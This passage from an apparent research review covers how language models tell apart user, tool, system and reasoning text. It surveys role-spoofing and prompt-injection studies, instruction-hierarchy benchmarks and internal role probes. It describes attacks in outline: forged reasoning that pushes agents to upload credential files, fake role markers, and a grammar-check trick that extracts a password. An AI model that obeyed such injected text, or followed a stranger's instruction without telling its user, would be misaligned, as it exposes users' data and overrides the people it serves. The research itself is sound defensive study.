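Edelman and colleagues found that the results change with the exact wording of the question, so they doubt that models which do well in one condition do badly in the other as regularly as their charts suggest. They also don't think that a model uses the same mixture of cues in every context. They are more confident that forged messages work so well against agents because such messages usually combine both cues, and so mislead a model whichever cue it relies on.

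Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that, in three of four open-weight model families, real special tokens gave an injected instruction far more force than the same characters encoded as ordinary text. Instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, strengthened the preference for real special tokens in every pair of models they compared. Models therefore learn something about special tokens, but they often fail to learn that nothing else marks a boundary.

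### A toy model in three phases

To study how training could produce these habits, Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language. A conversation in it consists of user, tool and model messages, whose tokens have no meaning. The researchers draw the tokens at random from one of four distributions:

- one for user messages
- one for tool messages
- one for the model's replies to users
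- one for the model's replies to tools

The reply distributions are separate because an agent should react differently to a request than to a tool result. A network can predict the next token of a reply well only if it infers who sent the message before the reply.

Training has three phases, modelled on those of a real language model.

1. In pretraining, which lasts 500 steps, nine conversations in ten have no markers or role words. The rest have role words, and ordinary tokens mark where each message starts and ends. This imitates a large body of text that is mostly free-form but partly structured.
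2. In instruction tuning, which lasts 200 steps, real special tokens mark every message, and the content always suits the role. From this phase on, the network learns only from the model's replies.
3. In adversarial training, which lasts 400 steps, half of the conversations contain a tool message with user-like content or a user message with tool-like content. The reply that follows is always the right one for the true role.

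The researchers then tested the network on clean conversations and on three kinds of attack. In a content-only attack, a message has the right markers but its tokens come from the other role's distribution. In a structure-only attack, the ordinary markers from pretraining appear near the end of a message, as if another sender had begun, but the text continues in the original style. A full attack uses the same markers but also switches to the style of the supposed new sender. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the right reply distribution than to the alternative in KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

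After instruction tuning, the network was almost perfect on clean conversations and resisted structure-only attacks, but content-only and full attacks misled it. Its attention went almost entirely to nearby content, so it was judging by style even though every tuning conversation had contained reliable markers.

Adversarial training stopped content-only attacks from working but made the network vulnerable to structure-only attacks, which had failed before. Full attacks remained almost as effective. The network's attention had moved to the most recent role word that seemed to open a message, whether or not the marker in front of it was real. Three-layer networks behaved in much the same way.

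The training data explain why the network did not go on to learn the correct method. The imitation markers appeared only in pretraining, where they were the true boundaries. In the two later phases, a network that treated them as boundaries would therefore have produced the same replies as one that ignored them. In the two-layer construction, changing η on data without these markers changes no internal value or output, so training has no error to correct.

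Edelman and colleagues suggest that this could explain why commercial models now resist many injections but still accept forged user messages. The toy model shows that such a shift can happen, but not that it happened in any commercial model. Whether it did depends on which attacks developers train against and how much pretraining text contains markers like the ones attackers imitate. The researchers chose the one-in-ten share in the toy model themselves. They offer their construction as an illustration of how a network could work, and do not prove that training finds its weights.

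### Does resistance to one cue carry over to the other?

Edelman and colleagues looked for the same effect in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. They fine-tuned one copy on "Who Said What" questions about misleading content and another on questions about fake markers. They tested both copies using a question wording, settings and attacks that had not appeared in training. One of these attacks imitated the markers that Qwen models use. The table gives the share of correct answers.

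| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned the cue it was trained on perfectly, even for attacks that weren't in its training data, but almost none of that learning carried over to the other cue. The 36.2% result is the only sign of transfer, and the transfer disappears when the attack imitates Qwen's own markers, the format that most resembles a real boundary for this model.

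This supports only part of the account from the toy model. The toy network first resisted fake structure and later accepted it, whereas Qwen3.5-27B accepted it from the start, so fine-tuning could not make it worse. The fine-tuning therefore confirms that learning to resist one cue does not make a model resist the other, but it cannot show that a model shifts from relying on content to relying on structure. It also trained the model to answer questions about messages, which may differ from training it to act correctly on them.

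### Shortcuts between system and user messages

An earlier experiment on telling system messages from user messages showed the same pattern. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models trained to resist prompt injection learn to distinguish roles or only to recognise what attacks look like. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the hostile instruction is always in the user's message.

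They therefore put it in both places. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the original instruction-hierarchy work, then gave it system messages that told it to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. A sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints appeared either in the user's message, where it should have no force, or in the system message, where it would come from the operator. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%. Training meant to teach the ranking of roles had made the model less sensitive to roles, apparently because it had learned to react to the sentence itself. The check used only 50 samples, and a system message that contradicts itself has no single correct reading. Even so, the drop in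 sensitivity is hard to explain if the model had learned to use the role labels.

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 2,300 harmless examples. The system message set a task, and the user's text could be read either as material for the task or as a separate request. For example, the task might be to decide whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user's text might be a question about what would happen if humans lived forever. The model should classify the question rather than answer it. Because the training data contained no attacks, the model could not succeed by memorising them.

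In the test, the system message told the model to grant access only to a user who gave the right password. The attacks were user messages designed to bypass this check or extract the system message. The original model resisted at most 10% of the attacks in each of four collections. After training, it resisted 90% and 86% in two of them but only 33% in the other two.

In one failure, a user who gave no password asked for a grammar check of the phrase that grants access, and the model produced the phrase. In training, system messages had assigned grammar checks among other tasks. The researchers suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, identifying the system message by the type of task in it, so they swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation data. The model's outputs hardly changed, although a model that used the role labels should have treated the swapped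 instructions as data.

Adding exchanged examples to the training data raised resistance to between 72% and 96% across the four collections. But the improved model relied on a different shortcut. It began to obey the user when the researchers put a few general sentences, like those telling a model it is an AI assistant, before the password instruction. In a simplified version of the test, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm when placed after the instruction.

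The added sentences might have had their effect through their meaning, so Wang and colleagues varied only the instruction's distance from the start of the input. In one test they inserted blank filler before the instruction, and in another they left the text unchanged and altered only the numbers that mark each token's position. In both, the model followed the system message less reliably as the distance grew. It had learned to give special weight to whatever came first, and it treated the rest of the system message and the user's message alike.

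These were 2024 models with eight or nine billion parameters, and they had to distinguish system messages from user messages, not user messages from tool results. Wang and colleagues observed which instructions the models followed rather than asking them about sources, so the shortcuts they found affected behaviour, which "Who Said What" does not show.

### Why the training data do not settle the method

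Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data. They found examples in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

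They distinguish this from cases in which the training data reward a shortcut. One system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink may have carried information missing from the image, in which case a model that ignored it would have scored worse. In attribution, the correct method scores at least as well as any substitute, but ordinary conversations don't penalise the substitutes enough for training to remove them.

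Many of the toy model's 64 training runs ended with very similar patterns of attention, whereas underspecification alone might have let the method vary from run to run. This suggests that something steers training towards particular shortcuts. The most likely cause is pretraining, because most of the toy network's pretraining text had no markers, which left content as the main clue to who was speaking. Wang and colleagues similarly guess that pretraining gives real models strong ways to pick out the first tokens of their input but only weak ways to use message boundaries, because chat-formatted text is rare at that stage.

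*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses theoretically when transformers avoid learning shortcuts. The transformers are trained on data in which a rule based on position always gives the right answer, though the rule fails on sequences with a different layout. If the training data are diverse enough, the transformer doesn't learn this rule and instead learns an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what came after it.

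The right kind of variety in training data might therefore teach a model to track roles properly. But general diversity would not favour either of the structural methods in Edelman and colleagues' construction, because both use the same two-step pattern as an induction head, including the one that treats imitation markers as real. The training data would need conversations in which real and imitation markers indicate different roles, in enough forms that the model could not just memorise the imitations.

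Edelman and colleagues accept that developers may eventually solve the known forms of role spoofing by training on them, but they consider this approach brittle because each added case may teach the model only about that case. Wang and colleagues likewise expect developers to keep patching one shortcut and finding another. The Qwen result is some evidence for this view, since training on a handful of imitations protected the model against every new imitation in the test but didn't protect it against any of the misleading content.

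### Answers and actions

A model's answer about who sent a message matters for security only if it reflects what the model would do with that message. Edelman and colleagues found that it did in one test, where they exposed Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B to role spoofing and then asked them about the source of quoted parts of the tool output. The models misattributed a passage exactly when it came from an attack that had misled them, and they made no mistakes on 1,000 clean conversations.

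The agreement disappeared when the injected text also told the model how to answer questions about sources. Gemma 4 31B then almost always answered correctly that the text came from a tool, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 75% of cases, but the attacks still worked on both. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the model attributed the text correctly when the attacker can influence the answer.

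A model's answer about who wrote a text can also disagree with its behaviour when there is no attacker. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into a model's own earlier replies. The text often argued for an option that the model consistently rejected. They recorded whether the model said that the text was not its own and whether it returned to its usual preference. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two measures disagreed in 32% to 40% of trials, depending on the insertion method. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether the model disowned the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual one.

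Irrelevant factors also affected the answers. Some models were more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had succeeded, and hidden formatting tags left by the testing software changed the results. These findings concern text in the assistant's role, so they are only indirect evidence of how misleading answers about users and tools can be.

The layout of a conversation can change whether a model correctly identifies who said something. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models pairs of words and asked whether the user or the model had supplied the second word. When the question came immediately, the models recognised their own words every time. When it came after a block of pairs and the models got no feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. That averages about 57%, where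 guessing would give 50%, so the models were mostly inclined to credit the user with a word, whoever had supplied it.

Corrective feedback evened out the two figures without raising the average, and it led one model, Gemma 3 12B, to swap its answers systematically. A model that is wrong so consistently must still have some information about the source that its answers don't correctly reflect. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring attribution from the network's internal activity instead of its answers.

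## Experiments that set instructions from different sources against each other

Researchers can also study attribution by giving a model two conflicting instructions from different sources and recording which one it follows. This avoids asking the model about a source, since its answer may not match its actions. However, the outcome alone does not show whether a model that obeyed the wrong party had misidentified that party.

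### Does the higher-ranked source win?

In the simplest experiments, the operator's system message and the user's message conflict about the form of a reply. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences and the user's message fewer than five. Each rule in a pair was in the system message for some trials and in the user's message for others, so a model could not score well just by tending to write long replies.

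When the six models had only one rule to follow, they followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, they followed the system message in only 10% (Qwen2.5 7B) to 46% (GPT-4o mini) of replies. Telling GPT-4o in the system message that it must always follow the rule raised its score on short prompts from 47% to 64%. The models also had strong biases. When the user's message contained both rules without ranking them, all six favoured lower case over capitals.

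*IHEval* (2025) extended such tests to conversation history and tool outputs, using nine tasks that a program could score. It tested 13 models and found that they struggled to recognise which instructions had priority.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested newer models in 32 configurations on 2,323 conflicts, running each conflict five times. In some, the user asks for something the system message forbids. In the rest, the user makes an ordinary request and the conflicting instruction arrives in a tool result, such as an email or a product description. In some scenarios, the model acts as a simulated agent for coding, retail or health support and chooses its own tool calls. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the model complied with the higher-ranked source.

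| Model | System message against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 97.8%, and Qwen 3 235B had the worst, 32.9%. Grok 4.20 upheld the system message about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 but followed far more instructions from tool results.

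The models' resistance to instructions in tool results also depended on what the instructions were. On average, the models resisted 94% of instructions to close other support tickets and 87% of instructions to disclose another ticket's details, but only about half of instructions to change the form of the reply, such as by switching its language or adding a disclaimer. A model that ignored instructions purely because they came from a tool would have ignored both kinds equally. Many models therefore seem to respond partly to how harmful an instruction looks, or to tolerate small requests from a source they have identified correctly. Either way, tests with harmless instructions don't predict how often an agent would send out a private file.

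McCauley and colleagues also varied how strongly the system message warned against trusting tool outputs. With a detailed warning instead of none, Grok 4.20's compliance rose from 31% to 89%, while Qwen 3 235B's stayed near 5%. The warning did not change the role of any message. If it worked by making Grok 4.20 give less weight to tool messages, the model could already identify text from tools and had been giving it too much weight. But the warning may instead have made the model more likely to reject anything that resembled an attack, whoever sent it.

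### Separating position, role and label

These scores don't show which feature of a message the model was responding to. A system message usually comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy, and a model that ignores it may be giving too little weight to any of these features. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tried to separate them. In that paper, a label is a line of ordinary text that names the source, such as "Operator policy for this deployment". Anyone can type such a line, whereas the software assigns the role.

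The WhoWins benchmark has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five incompatible instructions. The instructions concern which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format output, in what order to take three steps, or whether to refuse an action. Their wording stays the same while their order, role and grouping into messages change. Code rather than a language model scores every reply.

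Laddha and colleagues ran WhoWins on 14 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 122 billion parameters. Twelve were from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The other two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which always reason. The resulting 26 configurations produced 1,887,356 scored replies. Failure rates in WhoWins may be higher than those of leading commercial models. On tool-result conflicts, McCauley and colleagues found an average compliance of 79% for closed models and 56% for open-weight ones.

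In one scenario, the task is to write the data that a web service returns about its accounts. Five sources each require a different style for the field names.

| Source | How the instruction reaches the model | Required style | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's policy | System message, with a text label | camelCase | accountId |
| Repository configuration | Same system message, with its own text label | PascalCase | AccountId |
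| User | User message, without a text label | kebab-case | account-id |
| Configuration tool | Tool message, with a text label | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | ACCOUNT_ID |
| Saved memory note | User message after the task, with a text label | snake_case | account_id |

Under the instruction hierarchy, the names should follow one of the two rules in the system message. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, instead called the configuration tool again and wrote the names in capitals with underscores. The model may have taken the tool's output for an instruction from a principal, or it may have given special weight to anything described as configuration. It may also have followed the tool's rule because the second call returned it again, making it the most recent instruction in the conversation. A single trial cannot distinguish these explanations, so Laddha and colleagues tested each feature in separate experiments.

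The next table summarises their main results by model family. The figures in all but the last row are shares of decided replies, those that carried out exactly one of the competing instructions.

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier instruction wins, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| Earlier instruction wins, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
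| Operator's instruction, sent first, beats a later one | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| User's instruction beats a tool result | 53–73% | 60–79% | 69–77% |
| Change when the operator's instruction is in the real system message rather than a labelled user message (sent first, tool and file tasks) | −49 to −6 points | −30 to −9 points | −14 to −11 points |

### Order and message boundaries

The first two rows compare the user's instruction with the memory note. Laddha and colleagues either put both in the message containing the task or sent each in its own message. In a single message, all the models followed the earlier instruction in 72% to 95% of decided replies. In separate messages, they followed it in only 23% to 63%. Both layouts used the same wording, the same roles and both orders of the instructions, so splitting the text into messages must have changed the result.

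The models therefore respond to message boundaries in some way, even though Edelman and colleagues found that models often misread them when asked who sent a passage. The experiment doesn't show that the models use boundaries to work out who is speaking, because both of its instructions had the user role and it did not test whether imitation boundaries would have the same effect.

When instructions from any two of the user, the tool and the memory note conflicted across separate messages, the Qwen models tended to follow the later one. Qwen 3 followed it 69% to 89% of the time and Qwen 3.5 60% to 81%, but gpt-oss only 51% to 58%. On Qwen 3, the advantage of coming later shrank by 17 to 29 points when both instructions came before the task. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model may read an instruction placed after the task as a correction to it. An agent receives most tool results after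 its user has set the task, so this tendency would favour a stranger's text whether or not the model mistook it for the user's.

### Does the system role protect a policy?

Laddha and colleagues tested the effect of a message's role separately from that of its text label. They put the operator's instruction, with the same label, in either the real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or a user message. When the instruction came first and the task was to call a tool or write a file, models in all 26 configurations followed it over the competing instruction less often when it was in the system or developer message than when it was in a user message.

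This result could come from the position of the tool list rather than from the system role weakening the policy. The chat templates of all three families write tool descriptions into the system or developer part of the input, so a policy in the system message sits beside the tool list, while a policy in the user message comes after it. No configuration showed a clear drop in format tasks, which offer no task tools. The experiment also had no version of the user message without the text label, so the label's own contribution is unknown. Still, operators who rely on the system message to protect a policy on tool use have reason to test whether it does.

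The evidence that role matters is clearer when the policy comes after the competing instruction. In about 88% of decided replies, gpt-oss followed a late developer message, compared with 54% to 63% when the same words were in a late user message. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages above user messages, which probably explains why this family also protected an early policy best. However, the family has only two models, and it differs from Qwen in chat format as well as training.

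Counting only decided replies also overstates how often gpt-oss follows the early policy, because it often asks a question instead of acting. The larger gpt-oss model followed the policy in 76% of decided replies but only 51% of all usable replies, and the smaller one in 63% and 35%. Asking is often the right response to a conflict, but it doesn't carry out the policy.

Most WhoWins instructions are single lines, which may make a policy easier to follow than it would be in a real product. For 50 scenarios, Laddha and colleagues placed each instruction inside realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words or a page of dated notes. The early policy's win rate fell from 76% to 46% on the smaller gpt-oss model and from 85% to 70% on the larger one. On the largest Qwen 3.5 model, with reasoning off, it fell from 47% to 15%. Some weaker results improved with realistic text.

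### User against tool, and conflicts among several sources

All 26 configurations followed the user's instruction more often than the one in the tool result, but the margin was clear in only 20. Even the configuration that favored the user most followed the tool result in more than a fifth of decided replies. Part of the user's advantage didn't depend on conflict, since most configurations also carried out a lone instruction more often when it came from the user than when a tool returned it, by as much as 25 percentage points.

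The tool in these trials reads configuration, which an agent often has good reason to follow, so a random web page might have less influence. Even so, following the user only slightly more often than the tool falls well short of what OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models.

An agent may also receive more than two conflicting instructions at once, and testing them in pairs cannot determine which one it will follow. Laddha and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models choosing between instructions A, B and C. The table shows how often each model uses each order of preference.

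| Order of preference | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 50% | 20% |
| B, then A, then C | 20% | 50% |
| C, then B, then A | 30% | 0% |
| C, then A, then B | 0% | 30% |

Both models follow A over B half the time, and follow either one over C 70% of the time. When all three conflict, however, Model 1 follows A in half its replies and Model 2 follows B in half. A security test that compared only pairs could therefore give two agents identical scores and fail to show that they favor different parties in a longer conversation.

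Laddha and colleagues fitted statistical models to the real models' two-way conflicts and used them to forecast conflicts among three and five sources. Adding the position of the task improved the forecast in every configuration. Adding a separate strength for each source, on top of an instruction's place in the order, improved it for both gpt-oss models and in 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but in only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 configurations. In most Qwen 3 configurations, knowing the source of an instruction therefore added little to the forecast once its place in the order was known.

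### Written claims of rank

Text labels can influence models even when the labels have no official standing. In the 2026 version of *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues report that claims of authority, expertise or consensus influenced models more than the system and user roles did. Laddha and colleagues describe one such framing, in which a user message attributes a rule to a chief executive. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn these social rankings from ordinary text during pretraining, and that later training on roles may not outweigh what they learned.

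Anyone can type a chief executive's title, so a model that responds more to titles than to roles could act on a stranger's message that includes one. The finding does not establish that the model mistakes the user for the executive, because it might correctly identify the user as the writer and still give extra weight to a rule attributed to the executive.

Trusted software can also deliberately write an instruction's rank into the text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, argue that agents need more than a few roles because they take instructions from administrators, group members, skill files and other agents. They propose that the software wrap each instruction in a numbered priority tag. Their benchmark, ManyIH, has 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels, and puts each task's conflicting instructions in one message.

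Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. Scores are low partly because a model passes a task only if it satisfies every instruction that should take priority. In half of the benchmark, tasks average nearly 13 such instructions. A model that satisfied each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about half of those tasks.

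Other results are harder to attribute to the marking. In one version of the benchmark, priorities are arbitrary numbers and the highest wins. Zhang and colleagues changed each number by up to three without changing the order, so the correct answers stayed the same. For five of six models, the results on at least 8% of the coding tasks still switched between pass and fail. Some of this could be ordinary variation between runs, but the new numbers would not affect a model that used only their order.

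Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy on coding tasks fell by 7 to 24 points as the number of levels rose from 6 to 12. They kept the number of winning instructions constant, but the 6-level version had no conflicts and the 12-level version had up to 11, so the drop reflects the difficulty of resolving conflicts as well as the number of levels. GPT-5.4's coding score rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort.

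### Wrong source or wrong ranking

Priority tags remove most of the uncertainty about attribution, because the model can read each instruction's rank beside it. In a simpler test in WhoWins, two instructions arrive in user messages with the same text label but different priority numbers, and the system message says that the lower number wins. Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning on, chose correctly in 98.5% of decided replies but followed the rule in only 87% of all usable replies. No configuration followed it in as many as 95% of usable replies. Mistaking one sender for the other cannot explain these failures, because both instructions appear to come from the same source.

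Both kinds of error remain possible in conflicts between real roles. Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in models' internal representations in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. Models' replies reveal little about it. Laddha and colleagues searched replies for phrases that mention a conflict or hedge about it, and found them in at most 2.92% of decided replies to two-way conflicts. Keyword searches miss some wordings, and decided replies exclude those in which a model only asked what to do. Even so, a user whose agent has followed somebody else's instruction will rarely learn from the reply that there was a conflict.

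The models in *Control Illusion* acknowledged a conflict more often, in 0.1% to 20.3% of replies, but differed in what they did next. When GPT-4o acknowledged a conflict, it followed the user's rule in fewer than 1% of cases, though it satisfied neither rule in about half. Llama 3.1 70B acknowledged conflicts most often, yet it followed the user's rule over the system message's in 38% of those replies. Because those replies acknowledged the conflict, the failures did not come from overlooking the system message.

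## Measurements of who the model takes to be speaking

A model's reply rarely shows why it followed one party and not another, and the model can answer wrongly when asked directly about a sender. Several research groups have therefore examined the numbers a model computes while processing text, before it replies, for signs of who it takes to be speaking. This requires access to the model's internals, so nearly all of the published work uses open-weight models.

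### How a role probe works

At every layer, a transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which encodes information about the token and its context. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to read one property from the hidden state. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, without changing the network. If such a simple calculation recovers the property on new text, the hidden state must contain it in an accessible form.

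Ye and colleagues wanted a probe for role that would measure the effect of role tags, the special tokens and role words that open and close each message. Ordinary conversations would have been poor training data because a message's style nearly always matches its role. A probe trained on them could learn that questions come from users and structured data from tools, and would then measure style instead of the effect of the tags.

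The researchers avoided this by keeping the text the same and changing only the tags. They took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made five versions of each by wrapping it in system, user, tool, assistant or reasoning tags. Reasoning, or chain of thought, is the working that some models write before an answer. When one role's tags would have pushed the passage further along in the input, the researchers added filler to the other versions so that position gave no clue to the role. The probe could then distinguish the versions only by how the tags had affected the hidden states of the passage's own tokens.

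For a token t with hidden state h_t, the probe gives each role r the probability

P(r | h_t) = exp(w_r · h_t + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h_t + b_s),

where w_r and b_r are the weights learned for role r, and the sum covers all the roles. Ye and colleagues call P(user | h_t) the token's Userness. Toolness, Assistantness, Systemness and CoTness (for reasoning) are the equivalents for the other roles. These scores add up to one, so a token cannot score highly for two roles at once.

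### Same words, different tags

They first tried the probe on a conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. They ran the text through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside a single user message. The table gives each kind of text's average score for its original role.

| Text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
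| User's questions | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's answers | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The results with correct tags show that the probe works on real dialogue, although its training data contained none. Removing the tags hardly changed the scores. Since the probe had learned only the effects of tags, text that sounds like reasoning must affect the hidden states in much the same way as real reasoning tags. When the tags and the style conflicted, the scores matched the style, and the reasoning inside user tags scored only 2% for Userness.

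Ye and colleagues then tested four models on 200 conversations. They kept the user messages, had each model write its own replies, and wrapped each whole conversation in tool tags. This setup resembles the inbox example. The table shows the scores for the user messages.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
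| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. If the tags determined the role, Userness inside them would be close to zero and Toolness close to 100%. The tags had no more effect on the models' own replies, which still scored 85% to 98% Assistantness inside them.

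These scores don't prove that the models failed to represent the text as tool output. A transcript inside a tool result does contain a user's words, and a model might represent both that a user wrote them and that a tool returned them. Because the scores must add up to one, a high Userness score could hide a weaker but still usable representation of the text as tool output.

### Forged reasoning

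To test whether misattribution affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues used an attack designed to work only if a model mistakes outside text for its own reasoning. They had another model write passages that imitated the target's reasoning and concluded that a forbidden request was allowed, then put these passages in user messages or on web pages.

In the agent task, a model with access to a command line had to summarise a web page containing a hidden request to upload a file of credentials. Plain injections succeeded on at most 2% of 100 pages, except with gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded on 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised success to 56–70% on every model. The chat tests used 313 harmful requests, which succeeded at most 4% of the time alone or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, success rose above 80% on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to 17–52% on three GPT-5 models.

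The quality of the argument made little difference. Passages with obviously absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But rewriting the same arguments without the characteristic style of the model's reasoning reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

The probe scores on gpt-oss-20b changed in the same direction. The forged passages averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. The rewritten versions, whose true role was user, scored 29% CoTness and 63% Userness.

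### Role scores and obedience

Ye and colleagues next tested whether the scores predict which attacks succeed. They pooled the 313 forged passages with their 313 rewritten versions and sorted all 626 into bands by CoTness. Attacks in the lowest band succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest band 90%. Pooling must account for part of this rise, because as a group the forged passages scored higher and succeeded more often than the rewritten ones.

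The agent trials are more informative because the hidden request had the same words every time. The researchers wrote 212 frames to put around it. Some stated plainly who the text came from, some imitated the message formats of other models, and 30 gave no sign of a role. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers put the request, inside a randomly chosen frame, into one of ten Wikipedia pages and asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise the page. They measured Userness only on the words of the request. Attacks succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest band of Userness and 70% in the highest.

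Frames that attributed the request to the user made up 24% of all frames but all of the top 5% by Userness. Such frames might be better attacks for other reasons, so the researchers fitted a regression that controlled for the declared source. Userness still predicted success, and a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds by an estimated factor of about 1.8.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted the role probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. It put outside content in a marked part of the user's message, so it measured Systemness, the score for a role more privileged than the user's. The results are given as AUROC, here the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen, AUROC was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones.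 The gap was much smaller on Gemma, at 0.80 and 0.76.

The choice of attacks may have contributed to these gaps. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that presented the instruction as authoritative, and these versions account for 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma. However, a probe trained to distinguish injected prompts from clean ones showed the opposite pattern on Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.90 for failed attacks and 0.64 for successful ones. An obvious attack may be easy for the probe to detect and also easy for the model to refuse, which would explain why detecting an attack and predicting its success are different tasks.

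The closest match between attribution and behaviour comes from the test in which Edelman and colleagues asked two models about the source of passages. The models misattributed exactly the passages from attacks that had worked. The published figures show no misattributions in clean conversations and misattributions every time in attacked ones. They don't include a separate figure for failed attacks, which would be a harder test because a model might misattribute an injected passage and still refuse to act on it.

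Edelman and colleagues trained a role probe on conversations made of random tokens. The probe agreed with the models' behaviour even where the models' answers to questions about sources did not. It flagged every attack whose text also told the models how to answer those questions.

### Does misattribution cause the obedience?

Ye and colleagues argue that a forged cue causes role confusion, which in turn causes the model to obey. Their agent trials support part of this account. They assigned the frames at random and kept the request the same, so the frames must have caused the differences in success. The frames also changed Userness. But the researchers never changed Userness without changing the text, so the frames could have affected obedience in some other way.

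A label can change how much a model relies on a text without changing who seems to have written it. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) measured how often models adopted a misleading answer when only the label in front of it changed. In a short-answer test, they adopted it 76.0% of the time after the label "Reference", 52.6% after "Instruction" and 5.2% after "Example", none of which names a sender. Frames that name the user could also work partly by making the text more persuasive.

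The absurd justifications worked almost as well as the plausible ones, which is evidence against persuasion by argument. Persuasion by tone is still possible, because text that sounds like careful deliberation might have more influence whoever wrote it. Rewriting the text would remove that advantage along with the resemblance to the model's own reasoning.

Persuasiveness alone would not easily explain the probe scores, though. The probe was trained on identical passages in different tags, so whatever it measures must respond to real tags as well as to forged cues. Userness might measure "text to act on" rather than "text from the user", which would fit both conditions because user tags in ordinary training mark text that the model should act on. A model could then correctly register that an email came from a stranger and still treat its last lines as a task.

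Some evidence suggests that models can recognise a danger without acting on it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps where a probe had detected Qwen3-8B's exposure to an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

A more direct test edits the hidden states while leaving the text unchanged. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Readable Before Actionable* with small open models, mainly Qwen-2.5-7B. They use "role" to mean whether a command is an instruction to carry out or data to process. In their main probe test, commands in both roles arrived in a user message, so the probe measured authority rather than the speaker's identity. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 even when the test reversed the pairing of quotation marks and roles used in training.

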